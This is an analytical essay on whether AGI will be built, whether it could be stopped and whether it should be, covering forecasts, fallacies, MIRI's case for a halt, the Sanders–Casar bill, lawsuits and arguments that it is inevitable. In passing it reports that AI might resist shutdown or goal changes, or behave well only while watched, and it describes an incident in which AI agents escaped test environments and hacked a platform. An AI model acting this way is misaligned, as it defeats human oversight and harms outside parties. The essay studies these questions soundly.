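# Will AGI be built, could it be stopped, and should it be built? Three claims that are often confused

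## Three different claims about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that people can do. Several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it, and governments, investors and critics disagree about what should happen next. People on every side say that AGI "is coming", a phrase with three meanings that are easy to confuse. The forecast, which usually includes a date, is that somebody will probably build AGI. The unstoppability claim is that no person, company, state or feasible coalition could prevent it. The endorsement is that people ought to build it.

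Commentators drew very different conclusions from a March 2025 *New York Times* podcast episode called "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", in which the columnist Ezra Klein talked to Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Gary Marcus, in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, took it as both an overconfident forecast and a recommendation, writing that Klein "urges you to get with the program". A commenter under *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* on the forum LessWrong drew the opposite conclusion, writing that if the government really knew this, it would be rushing to nationalise or ban the technology. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites the episode to support a third point, that the US government has made itself the "chief enabler" of the companies racing to build AGI.

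### What counts as AGI

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, and the researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "AGI" among computer scientists in 2001, according to *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). A small, unfashionable group used it at the time. Goertzel told George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines.

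Current definitions of AGI differ considerably. *A Definition of AGI* defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it against an established psychological model of human abilities. Google DeepMind opened an essay platform called the DeepMind Institute in September 2026, and its launch essay defines AGI as having all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg prefers a scale. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" as one that covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after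 minimal AGI. Two people who disagree only about which definition to use can therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart.

By September 2026 the disagreement about what "AGI" means had become a disagreement about whether AGI already existed. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Constantin reports that Legg called it premature to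 say that AGI had been achieved. Legg's colleague Demis Hassabis expects it in two to three years. By AGI Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, according to Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

Superintelligence goes further than AGI and means AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Musser notes that the two ideas have begun to merge, although breadth and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely construct an argument, yet Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, counts them as general and dates AGI from their arrival. The distinction matters for prevention because many proposed bans target superintelligence and would still allow AGI. Someone who agrees with Huang has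 to accept that it is too late to prevent AGI, but can still hold any view on whether to prevent superintelligence.

### What would count as evidence

The three claims need different kinds of evidence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classifies the premises behind prominent people's statements about AI risk as factual, forecast, causal or definitional. It finds eight premises behind the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can guarantee permanent control over AGI or superintelligence. Four are factual (for example, that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely), two are causal and one is a definition. Only one is a forecast, which is that AI systems will keep improving and will eventually modify themselves. None is a value judgement, so someone who accepts all eight still needs another premise to conclude that people should not build AGI.

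The evidence that bears on the forecast includes what current systems can do, how fast they are improving, how much money and computing power is going into them, and what informed people expect. Arguments about whether AGI is possible in principle are relevant too. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. The usual reply is that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems, but the essay maintains that this reply establishes nothing. Such an argument has more evidence to explain away each year, and serious people now dispute whether AGI is already here. But if it were sound, the forecast would be false whether or not anyone tried to stop AGI.

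The claim that AGI is unstoppable depends on facts about people and institutions: who controls the specialised chips, whether a government could detect a forbidden project, whether rival states would keep an agreement, and whether states have ever given up a technology they wanted. We can't answer these questions with benchmark scores. When a model proves hard theorems, we learn that AGI is closer, but not whether Washington and Beijing could agree to switch off data centres.

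The claim that AGI should be built also depends on facts, mainly about likely benefits and harms, but facts alone can't settle it. People still have to decide how much risk is worth taking for how much gain, who gains, and who has the right to choose for everyone. Two people who make the same predictions may never agree on these questions.

### Why none of the claims entails another

A forecast can be right about something that people could easily have prevented, as when a houseplant dies of drought in a home with running water. The claim that AGI can't be stopped also doesn't imply that it will be built. Perhaps nobody could halt the attempts, but they would fail anyway because the problem is too hard or the money runs out. Neither claim implies that AGI should be built. People expect to grow old and cannot prevent it, but few would recommend it. The claim that AGI should be built doesn't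 imply that it will be, since many things that people ought to build never get built.

The claims do bear on each other as evidence. If nobody could stop AGI, then one of the routes by which the forecast might fail is closed, and the forecast should go up. That is a weaker relation than entailment, and it leaves room for quite a range of combinations:

- Likely, preventable and bad: campaigners for an international ban, who expect AGI if nobody acts and for that reason want somebody to act.
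- Likely, unstoppable and good: enthusiasts who think competition guarantees AGI and would like it sooner.
- Likely, unstoppable and bad: pessimists who expect a catastrophe and see no coalition capable of averting it.
- Likely, open to some control over its pace, and good if safe: roughly where Legg stands, since he called a proposal to slow down the release of the most advanced models (without pausing it) "worth considering".
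- Unlikely soon, but momentous: Marcus, who doubts that AGI is imminent and agrees with Klein that it will matter a lot when it comes.
- Doubtful, but intolerable if true: the LessWrong commenter, who is "very skeptical" of the companies' forecasts and thinks that anyone who believes them should demand drastic action.
- Impossible: *Why machines will still not rule the world*, on whose view there is nothing to stop.
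- Already here: Huang and Brockman, for whom the forecast has turned into a report.

### Two forecasters who both say 85%

A single probability can hide most of what matters about prevention. Suppose that two forecasters both put the chance of AGI by some date at 85%. Each has reached the figure by way of two cases, one in which governments or others make a serious effort to prevent AGI, and one in which they do not. Write E for the effort and A for AGI. Then

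P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E).

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious effort | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of AGI if there is an effort | 40% | 82% |
| Chance of AGI if there is none | 90% | 88% |
| Sum | 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85 | 0.41 + 0.44 = 0.85 |

The first forecaster thinks a serious effort would cut the chance of AGI by 50 percentage points, and says 85% mainly because they think such an effort is improbable. The second thinks an effort has a 50% chance of happening and would cut the chance of AGI by only six points. If the major powers announced a credible treaty tomorrow, their estimates would fall from 85% to 40% and 82%, respectively. A campaign that only raised the chance of an effort from 10% to 50% would still lower the first forecaster's estimate to 65%.

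In a more extreme case, a forecaster gives a 15% chance of an effort to stop AGI, and is certain that the effort would succeed and that AGI would be built without it. This forecaster also arrives at 85%, but believes that AGI is completely preventable. Even a 99% forecast does little to support the claim that AGI is unstoppable, since it could come from somebody who thinks prevention would be simple but sees only a 1% chance of anyone trying. A high forecast shows that AGI will probably arrive, but forecasters have to be asked separately how likely it would be to arrive against determined opposition.

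The chance of AGI if there is an effort to stop it also needs careful interpretation, because it describes only the worlds in which an effort happens, and these may be unusual. Governments might act only when AGI is visibly months away, in which case it would often arrive despite their efforts. Similarly, people in hospital die more often than people at home, but this isn't a reason to avoid hospitals. A minister wants to know how much the effort itself would change the chance of AGI, with everything else held equal. The estimate measures that only if the worlds with an effort are otherwise like the worlds without one.

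A related mistake is to drop the condition altogether. Norman Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, imagines a patient, Josephine, who has pneumonia, from which 98% of patients recover. She is also over eighty, and 23% of pneumonia patients that age recover. She has congestive heart failure as well, and for patients with that the figure is 11%. All these statistics can be true together, so none of them is simply Josephine's chance of recovery. Each probability depends on the information used to calculate it. The same applies to a conditional forecast of AGI, such as "85% if research continues undisturbed", which is the kind of forecast some expert surveys ask for. Anyone who quotes the 85% as the chance of AGI has assumed, without saying so, that nobody will disturb the research.

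### Stopped by whom, and for how long

"Nobody can stop it" combines several claims. An engineer who resigns from an AI company does not stop AGI, because the company will hire another. A company that gives up may only be replaced by a competitor. A single state could close the laboratories on its own territory, but the work could continue abroad. Even if all of this is true, a coalition of the states that matter might be able to stop AGI. Concluding that AGI can't be stopped because nobody can stop it alone is the same kind of mistake as concluding that voters can't swing an election because no single voter can.

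Whether AGI could be stopped also depends on how long the halt would need to last. Delaying AGI makes it arrive later, while preventing it means that nobody builds it for as long as the prevention lasts. A coalition might be able to stop AGI for ten years but not for a hundred, because chips get cheaper, methods spread and governments change. So someone can consistently believe that a ten-year halt is practical and that nothing will prevent AGI forever. Whether a ten-year halt would be worthwhile depends on what people would do with the time.

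The claim that AGI is unstoppable also depends heavily on what "feasible" means. On a generous reading, a coalition is feasible if its members have the power to stop AGI, should they decide to. A strict reading also requires some chance that they will decide to. This brings the claim close to a political forecast that nobody will stop AGI because nobody will want to enough. That may well be correct, but being unwilling is a different obstacle from being unable, and the claim is particularly odd coming from the people who would make the decision. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the United States Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, describes Senator Richard Blumenthal arguing that attempts to pause or curb AI are unfeasible, though as a senator he could help make them feasible.

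The same study quotes William Dally, a senior vice president at Nvidia, who told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can read the published algorithms. This is hard to dispute for existing AI, since no government can unpublish a paper. It is much weaker support for the claim that nobody could prevent AGI, which depends on whether developers need anything else, such as enormous quantities of the chips that Nvidia sells, and whether a government could control it. The hearings were about AI in general, and much of the talk about inevitability also fails to distinguish AGI from existing AI. As a result, evidence that today's chatbots cannot be recalled gets counted as evidence about systems that nobody has trained yet.

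### From "it will" to "it must"

Two old errors of reasoning help lead people from the forecast that AGI will be built to the claim that it can't be stopped. The first concerns words like "must" and "has to". Swartz illustrates it with his brother Paul, who has one daughter and two sons. If Paul has one daughter and two sons, then he has to have at least one son. He does have those children, but it doesn't follow that he has to have at least one son, because he might have had no children at all. The "has to" belongs to the whole conditional, but English grammar makes it easy to attach it to the second half.

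In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", the premises are □(H → S) and H. They yield S but not □S, which would require □H, that Paul could not have failed to have those three children. Logicians call inferring □S from these premises a modal fallacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will* identifies this fallacy as the source of the old worry that if God knows what you will do, you cannot do otherwise. Uzquiano, in *Fatalism*, finds the same mistake in the argument that if there will be a sea battle tomorrow, then there must be one. It is necessary that if the battle will happen, it will happen, but whether it happens still depends on what the admirals do.

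The modern counterpart is an argument from the general progress of technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states it most carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), where he calls it the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". The reasoning is that short-term choices affect only the order of discovery, because a neglected line of research gets easier as instruments and understanding improve elsewhere, until even a small effort is enough to finish it.

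Apply the conjecture to AGI and the inference looks short. AGI is an important capability, some possible technology could provide it, and so it is bound to come. But the conjecture is a conditional, and what follows from it is that AGI will come if development efforts continue. To reach "AGI must come" one has to add that development efforts must continue, or in other words that nobody could bring them to an end. That is the unstoppability claim, or most of it, and the conjecture was supposed to be the argument for it. (One also has to add that AGI is possible in the first place, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* denies.)

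Bostrom is more cautious than many who reason this way. He notes that the conjecture is not a tautology and could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have, even though science as a whole continues. Supporters of a permanent ban on AGI want exactly the second outcome, in which work on AGI stops while medicine, physics and the rest of computing continue. Anyone who cites the conjecture against them assumes that no such exception will occur. One can fairly reply that such exceptions are hard to maintain, because every advance in a neighbouring field makes the banned step easier. This is a serious objection over centuries but a much weaker one over a decade, because the conjecture includes no timeline. Bostrom explicitly accepts that the direction of research funding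 affects which capabilities arrive sooner.

### The idle argument

The second error also goes back to antiquity. Cicero reports it in *De Fato* ("On Fate"; the Logic Museum has the Latin text with an English translation). Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to, calling one won't change that. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero explains that philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who followed it would spend life doing nothing. He adds that the argument works just as well without fate, as long as "You will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

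Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed that everything happens by fate but still rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. It might be a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever he does. But it is a complex fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus. Laius can't be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman, because sleeping with a woman is part of how he comes to have one. Nor can Milo be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, if you are fated to recover through a doctor's help, you are also fated to call the doctor.

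"AGI is coming whether or not we regulate it" has the form of the idle argument when its only support is a forecast. If the forecast is true, that may be because legislators will decline to regulate, investors will keep paying and governments will keep helping. The AI Now Institute complains that officials treat the race to AGI "as though" it "has its own momentum" while they support it with public investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction. If that support is part of why AGI is coming, then its coming resembles Milo's match, and a legislator who cites the forecast as a reason not to regulate is citing an outcome that depends partly on legislators not regulating.

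Philosophers still debate the ancient puzzle. According to the entry on fatalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrysippus's reply to the original argument "seems exactly right", but it is unclear where the version without fate goes wrong. *Alexander of Aphrodisias’ Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later form of the argument, by the Aristotelian commentator Alexander, as a real difficulty for the Stoics. These doubts concern people who think that everything is fated. Someone who gives AGI an 85% chance accepts that it may not happen, and so cannot rely on the fatalist's premises.

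Chrysippus's reply does not show that the doctor will help. Some illnesses run their course regardless, and the second forecaster above, with 82% and 88%, thinks AGI is like one of them. This view is reasonable, and it needs good evidence about supply chains, rivalries, secrecy and what a treaty could enforce.

### From "is" to "ought"

Even a proof that nobody could stop AGI would not show that it should be built. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who remarked in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. The vocabulary of technology makes this step easy to miss. Bostrom avoids calling the growth of technical capability "progress" because the word implies that things are getting better, and he prefers the neutral "technological development". He also notes that obtaining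 a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

If nobody can prevent AGI, then nobody has a duty to prevent it, but it doesn't follow that building it would be right. People who cannot stop a flood may still have a duty to help their neighbours move upstairs, and they certainly have no duty to open the floodgates. Similarly, showing that AGI should be prevented doesn't show that it can be. If AGI would be a disaster, that is an excellent reason to look for a way to prevent it, but there may not be one.

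Swartz discusses a puzzle, first published by the philosopher James William Forrester in 1984, that closely resembles some real arguments about AGI. Smith is going to murder Jones. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently, since one should not cause needless suffering. But nobody can murder gently without murdering, so it seems that Smith ought to murder Jones. Swartz finds the same mistake here as in the case of Paul's sons, with "ought" in place of "must". The obligation applies to the whole conditional, that if Smith murders then he murders gently, and Smith can meet it by not murdering Jones. The parallel argument about AGI is that somebody is going to build it, whoever builds it ought to build it safely, and so a careful developer ought to build it. The directors of the DeepMind Institute write that this is "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely". Almost everyone can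 agree that AGI should be built safely if it is built, but one can hold that view and also think that nobody should build it.

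## Those who expect AGI and want to prevent it

Many people who think AGI is coming soon want governments to stop it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, has argued for this more insistently than anyone. MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* sets out the case. In the same year, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

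### The case for a halt

MIRI worries mainly about superintelligence, but it expects AGI to lead to it quickly, because computers would keep their other advantages once they matched people at thinking. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can often enlarge an AI system just by connecting more chips. AI systems that can do AI research can also help build their successors. In the game of Go, computers took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

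MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because a system that didn't could not complete long and complicated tasks. The chess program Stockfish does this without needing human-like desires, finding another route towards a win whatever its opponent plays. A superintelligence that worked this way in the real world would have a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, since either would make it less likely to achieve them. It would also have a use for more resources, including the ones that people need to live.

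This argument depends on MIRI's claim that developers can't give the system good goals. A modern AI system's internal workings are produced by training, not written by hand. Training rewards good behaviour, but a system might behave well only while people are watching. The first full test would come when the system was already powerful enough to kill everyone, so developers couldn't learn from a failure. This is a strong argument that they couldn't be sure of success, but a weaker one that they would almost certainly fail. MIRI adds that most possible goals would be bad for humanity. But training doesn't pick goals at random, so much of the risk depends on how closely it can control a system's goals.

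These predictions are conditional. MIRI's researchers think the result will be a catastrophe "if smarter-than-human AI is developed this decade". They put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% "in the absence of an aggressive near-term policy response", so the figure doesn't apply if governments do respond that way. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* says that, "on the present trajectory", it would not be surprising if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, but it would be surprising if it were still more than twenty years away.

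In *The Problem*, MIRI says that survival will probably require a long delay, perhaps long enough for several generations of researchers, and that it seems "extremely unlikely" that the world has that much time. This is presumably another forecast for the present trajectory, since the essay goes on to explain how governments could gain the time. But MIRI doesn't state that condition here, so on its own the passage sounds like a claim that nobody can stop AGI, and critics who call MIRI fatalistic can fairly point to it.

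The journalist Garrison Lovely rejects the claim that AGI is unstoppable. "No technology is inevitable, not even something as tempting as AGI", Lovely wrote in a 2025 essay for *The Guardian*, part of which also appeared in the newsletter Obsolete. Lovely quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", and replies that technology is the product of deliberate human choices. That is true, but human choices can also produce outcomes that no individual can prevent, such as traffic jams. Lovely therefore also has to claim that people can shape the forces behind technology, and says history shows they have done so before.

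The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It gives no date for superintelligence and no argument that a prohibition would work, so people who disagree about both can sign it. Its signatories range from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the former White House strategist Steve Bannon.

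### What a warning has to assume

A campaign to prevent AGI needs the forecast, because there is no point in banning something that nobody will manage to build. It also needs the unstoppability claim to be false. Suppose that a campaign raises the chance of a serious effort to prevent AGI by an amount *d*. In the notation used earlier, where E is the effort and A is AGI, the chance of AGI then falls by

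*d* × [P(A if not E) − P(A if E)].

The difference in brackets is close to zero if AGI is very unlikely even when nobody resists it, and zero if AGI is equally likely whether or not anyone resists. For the forecaster who thought an effort would make only six points' difference, a campaign that raises the chance of an effort by 40 points cuts the chance of AGI by only 2.4 points. That forecaster might still want to join the campaign, because cutting the risk of extinction by 2.4 points would be worth a great deal.

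A hurricane warning is useful even though nobody can stop the hurricane, because people can board up their windows and leave. On MIRI's account, people couldn't escape the catastrophe it warns about, so the warning is of little use unless the catastrophe can be prevented. This gives MIRI an unusually strong motive to believe that prevention is possible, but the motive isn't evidence that it is. A section heading in *The Problem*, "Catastrophe can be averted via a sufficiently aggressive policy response", is close to true by definition, since a response that failed would not have been sufficient.

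MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI. They would identify everyone who develops it, track the specialised hardware, confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order a shutdown and how. MIRI thinks the off switch might win support from people who don't want a full ban, because it would also help with smaller accidents. But it admits that a worldwide halt is "a large ask". It also accepts that a cautious project can't stop reckless ones by halting, that the United States and a few close allies could not do enough, and that clear evidence of danger might not produce the political will to act. So MIRI agrees with most of what people mean when they say that nobody can stop AGI, but it thinks some coalition could.

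### The bill and the lawsuit

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that reflects this position, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

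The bill would ban AGI as well as superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as including AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, which also describes AGI. The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Examples in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction.

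A hostile analysis, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), counts six such characteristics, the first being the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The sponsors said when presenting the bill that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI. From this, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and this version might attract some Republicans.

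The sponsors put their case conditionally, as MIRI does, but with less confidence about the outcome. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Casar said that "if we allow Artificial Superintelligence to be built", it could put Americans' lives at risk. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders conceded in a Senate speech in December that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". On this reasoning, a chance of extinction much smaller than 90% would be enough to justify a ban.

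The bill would bind only people and companies subject to American law, although it would commit the government to seeking a worldwide ban. Some in the technology industry object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Casar replied, according to Roll Call, that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments is "not how this works in any other industry". His reply addresses companies that would like to regulate themselves, but not the worry about foreign competitors, which MIRI shares.

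*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September and had not moved by 2 December. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. If it passed, it would still need either the signature of President Trump, who said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

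Other campaigners have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). The case rests on California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked an outside platform. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing AGI at all. They also complain that no other industry is allowed to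 treat its unsafe products "as inevitable".

The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. Even a complete victory would leave every other developer, in the United States and abroad, free to continue, so it would probably delay AGI rather than prevent it. The campaigners also don't all agree on methods. In September, one plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and called for "a more measured approach".

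### When slowing down was unthinkable

A few years ago, many of the people most afraid of AI would have dismissed such campaigns as hopeless. The researcher Katja Grace recalls in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022) that people working on AI safety commonly advised each other not to speed AI up but avoided discussing how to slow it down. In Grace's parody of their conversations, one group tries to save the world by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness and gives up after fifteen years. When others suggest stopping the dangerous AI instead, the group dismisses the idea as delusional because it would require coordinating a lot of people.

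Grace's main complaint is that researchers put enormous effort into very hard technical problems but took the difficulty of coordination as a reason not to try. In Grace's view, it was far from obvious that persuading people not to build a dangerous machine would be harder than designing a safe version first. Grace allows that other parts of a large community may have been different, and leaves open whether any particular attempt to slow AI down would be wise.

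Grace's second, more tentative diagnosis is that people tend to treat any nonzero force as if it were arbitrarily strong. They conclude that if AI can't be stalled forever, it can't be stalled at all, that a regulation is worthless if it would miss one dangerous project, and that if there is money in AI, no drawback could outweigh it. Anyone who dismisses the San Francisco lawsuit because it covers only five companies is making this mistake. Real pressures are finite, and sometimes surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, and infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody made a serious attempt to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have deliberately held back.

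Safety advocates have also slid from "it will" to "it must". They began with a reasonable forecast that AGI would be hard to stop, then treated it as though nobody could even slow AGI down. Yudkowsky came close to this in April 2022, in a post that was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Kraus (2025), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for Lawfare, quotes his statement that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI "or even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". The statement confuses being unwilling to solve the problem with being unable to solve it.

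By 2025 MIRI was applying the double standard partly in reverse. *The Problem* doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could find a safe way to build superintelligence, because too few experts can tell good solutions from bad ones. Yet MIRI treats the lack of political will for a worldwide ban as something people can work to change. This may be defensible, because developers may get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, whereas governments can fix gaps in a ban if they notice them in time.

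### Arms races, futility and catching up

The most common reason for not slowing down is that somebody worse would win the race. Grace answers with some simple games. In an ordinary arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does, though both would be better off if neither built. Grace next supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose 10 and nobody wins anything. Your average result is now:

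| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

It now makes sense to copy the rival, so if each player expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build. Which game the players are in depends on the chance of disaster, *p*. Against a rival who holds back, building yields 9 − 20*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 45%. Against a rival who builds, building yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds 90%. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and different payoffs would give different thresholds. But the thresholds help explain why the two sides misunderstand each other. People who put the risk at 5% see an arms race that they had better win, whereas MIRI puts the risk so high that winning would have no expected benefit.

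The argument's weak point is that each player acts on their own estimate of *p*. A government that wrongly thinks AI is safe will still race, and Grace accepts that holding back may then be a mistake unless one can change the rival's mind. Grace would therefore start by talking to the rival. If China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

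Some people object that slowing AI is futile because everyone would "just die a few years later". This again treats a finite delay as worthless. A few more years of life for eight billion people would be valuable even if nobody used the time to make AI safer. Others make the opposite mistake and treat a ten-year delay as a commitment to do without powerful AI forever.

A more serious problem is that if developers stop training new models while chips and methods keep improving, they may make up much of the lost time as soon as the pause ends. The sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress. This is a reason to restrict hardware and research as well as finished models, as MIRI's plan would, but these wider restrictions make a halt harder to negotiate. Others say that safety research is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, so it would be better to slow down later. That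 could be right, but it depends on recognising when those systems are close, and MIRI doubts that anyone could.

Grace also quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who predicted that attempts to slow AI by regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses like new technology, and that such attempts would turn AI researchers against the safety community. Congress has not yet passed a law that slows AI, but the rest of the prediction looks worse after four years. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, and Swenson reports that some chief executives of leading AI companies support slowing down so that safety measures can catch up. In a Politico poll that Giella cites, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*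 (Scripps News, 2026) covers a September 2026 antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

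## Those who say AGI cannot be stopped and should come sooner

Some people who expect AGI think campaigns to halt it will fail, and hope they do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's *The future of AI is already written* (2025) argues this at length. The three had founded the San Francisco company Mechanize in April of that year, after working at Epoch AI, an institute that measures what AI models can do. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that Mechanize builds environments in which AI agents practise writing software and are graded on it, and that its stated mission is to automate every job.

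The essay is about the "full automation" of labour and never mentions AGI by name. Full automation covers physical work, so it needs capable robots as well as AGI, and a society that had AGI might still reserve some jobs for people. If full automation is inevitable, then so is AGI, or at least a collection of systems that amounts to it, though AGI could be inevitable even if full automation is not.

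### How the argument runs

Barnett and his co-authors argue that AI companies only seem to have a choice between building agents that replace workers and building tools that help them, because somebody will build the agents whatever Mechanize does. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a captain steering a ship. They think people can put barriers in the stream's way but can't keep the water from reaching the valley floor.

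The authors first argue that people discover technologies in an order set by what each one depends on. Nobody could have made a telescope before learning to grind lenses, for example. They call this structure of dependencies the "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The authors also point out that when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, Aztec and European civilisation had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency, the concept of zero,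 bureaucracies and standing armies. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

Next they argue that prevention fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do much the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They also cite failed attempts to control printing, industrial machinery and encryption. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but reply that it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

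They then apply the rule to AI. Since machines could in principle do any task, a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind. Tools that assist people wouldn't be enough to keep up, because a better vacuum cleaner still requires a person in the room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They conclude that full automation is inevitable. Under a separate heading, they argue that it is also desirable.

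This is a better argument than an appeal to technological progress alone. Bostrom's conjecture applies only if development continues, and Barnett and colleagues argue that it would because anyone who stopped would lose to those who didn't.

### What simultaneous invention proves

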